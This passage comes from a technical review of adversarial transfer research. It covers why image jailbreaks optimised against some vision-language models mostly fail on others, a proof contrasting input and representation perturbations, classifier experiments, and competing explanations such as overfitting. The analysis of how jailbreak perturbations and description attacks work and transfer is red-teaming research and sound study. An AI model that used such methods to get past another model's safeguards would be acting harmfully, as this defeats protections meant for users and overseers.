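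Simple processing of the input does not remove these perturbations. In tests by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A learned purifier called DISCO reduced it to 58.7%, the largest drop of the six defences they tried.

### A proposed explanation: inputs and representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer even though other attacks do. They propose that input perturbations can transfer because different models receive the same kind of input and learn similar responses to it. In their account, perturbations of a model's internal representations transfer only if the other model arranges its representations similarly.

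Their proof uses two networks that give identical outputs but represent the input differently. The first network computes a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network transforms that representation with an invertible matrix, and its weights undo the change:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If an attack adds δ to the input, both networks return w · φ(x + δ), so the perturbation has the same effect on each. If it adds δ to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), and these two changes can be very different.

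Suppose, for example, that H is 2 and the first network's "dog" score depends only on the first number. The other network has the two numbers swapped. Lowering the first number by 1 lowers the first network's score by 1 but leaves the other network's score unchanged.

For a perturbation of limited length, the most damaging direction for the first network lies along w. If Q is a rotation, the share of the damage that carries over to the second network is

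R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This transfer ratio is the counterpart of the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues derived for inputs. An R of 1 means full transfer, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the perturbation helps the second network.

Gupta and colleagues then choose the rotation at random. R has mean 0 and variance 1/H, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. With H = 1,024, its standard deviation is 1/32, so typically only about 3% of the effect carries over, in either direction. Their bound puts the probability that at least half carries over below 1 in 10⁵⁵. The typical damage falls as 1/√H, so quadrupling H halves it. They describe the damage as falling exponentially with H, but that rate applies to the chance of strong transfer.

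Both halves of the proof describe extreme cases. Input perturbations transfer perfectly because the proof assumes that the networks compute the same function, which real networks do only approximately. The random rotation removes any similarity between the networks' representations, but real networks that learn from the same data may share some.

Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment closer to practice, on image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization, each about 95% accurate. They took 20 images of one class and computed a single perturbation to make the networks assign all of them to another class. In one version they added the perturbation to the pixels, and in the others to the representation at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

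The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not been computed on. Perturbations of the representations worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on other networks, with some transfer at layer 1, where the networks have had the fewest layers in which to diverge. Using up to seven surrogates or a larger budget did not help. In similar experiments on language models, perturbations of internal vectors also transferred little, except between models with closely aligned representations.

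These results support the distinction, but the setting favors pixel perturbations. All ten networks have the same architecture and training data, and the smallest budget was 0.25, which is about four times the usual 16/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

### Does the explanation reconcile the two results?

Gupta and colleagues argue that the theory does not predict that image jailbreaks should transfer between VLMs, even though an image is an input. In their view, text is the real data of these models, while an image acts more like a perturbation of their activations, especially in VLMs that connect a separately trained encoder to a language model through an adapter. Text prompts optimised on some models can work on others, but when Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on held-out VLMs, the success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

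Their proof does not justify treating images this way. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, both VLMs received the same perturbed pixels and each computed its own representation of them. The proof classes this as an input perturbation, which transfers perfectly between models that compute the same function, even if their representations differ. Since the perturbations did not transfer, the VLMs must respond differently to these images. They may still agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on an image optimised to exploit one of them.

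The description attacks also perturb only the image, yet they transfer to VLMs with a variety of encoders. If all image perturbations behaved like perturbations of representations, these attacks should mostly fail as well.

A modified version of the theory fits both results better. Training on captions teaches each VLM to connect dog-like features from its encoder with the word "dog", whatever internal directions represent those features. A perturbation that makes several encoders respond as they would to a dog can then work on a new model, because that model's own projector and language model have learned to connect this response with the word. An image optimised directly to produce a particular kind of text answer may instead use a path through one model's projector and language model that no common training task has created in others. If so, transfer depends mainly on whether the models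 have learned the same response to what the perturbation adds, which is close to the shared-features explanation for classifiers.

The modified version also accounts for the exceptions that Schaeffer and colleagues found. VLMs that start from the same weights and train on overlapping data may still share some of these private paths, and further training would gradually change them. The modified version also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks can transfer when two VLMs' representations are similar enough after the projector. But no one has tested it against the alternatives, at least one of which is plausible.

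The jailbreak images may instead have overfitted. The loss Schaeffer and colleagues give averages over prompts and models, but not over image transformations. Description attacks without crops also performed badly. AttackVLM, an earlier method of this type, succeeded on only 2% of images against GPT-4o at a budget of 16, even with the lenient threshold. From that result alone, description attacks would have seemed as untransferable as the jailbreak images. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak images that do transfer and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate.

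Overfitting and a lack of shared responses could both contribute. The existing studies cannot separate their effects because they differ in the goal of the attack, the surrogates, the transformations and the measure of success. A cleaner experiment could test two harmless goals, each with and without random crops, and keep everything else the same. One set of perturbations would make a VLM describe a different object, and the other would make it write a fixed sentence unrelated to any picture. If the fixed sentence transferred poorly even with crops, that would favour a lack of shared responses as the explanation. If crops made both goals transfer about equally well, overfitting would be the better explanation.
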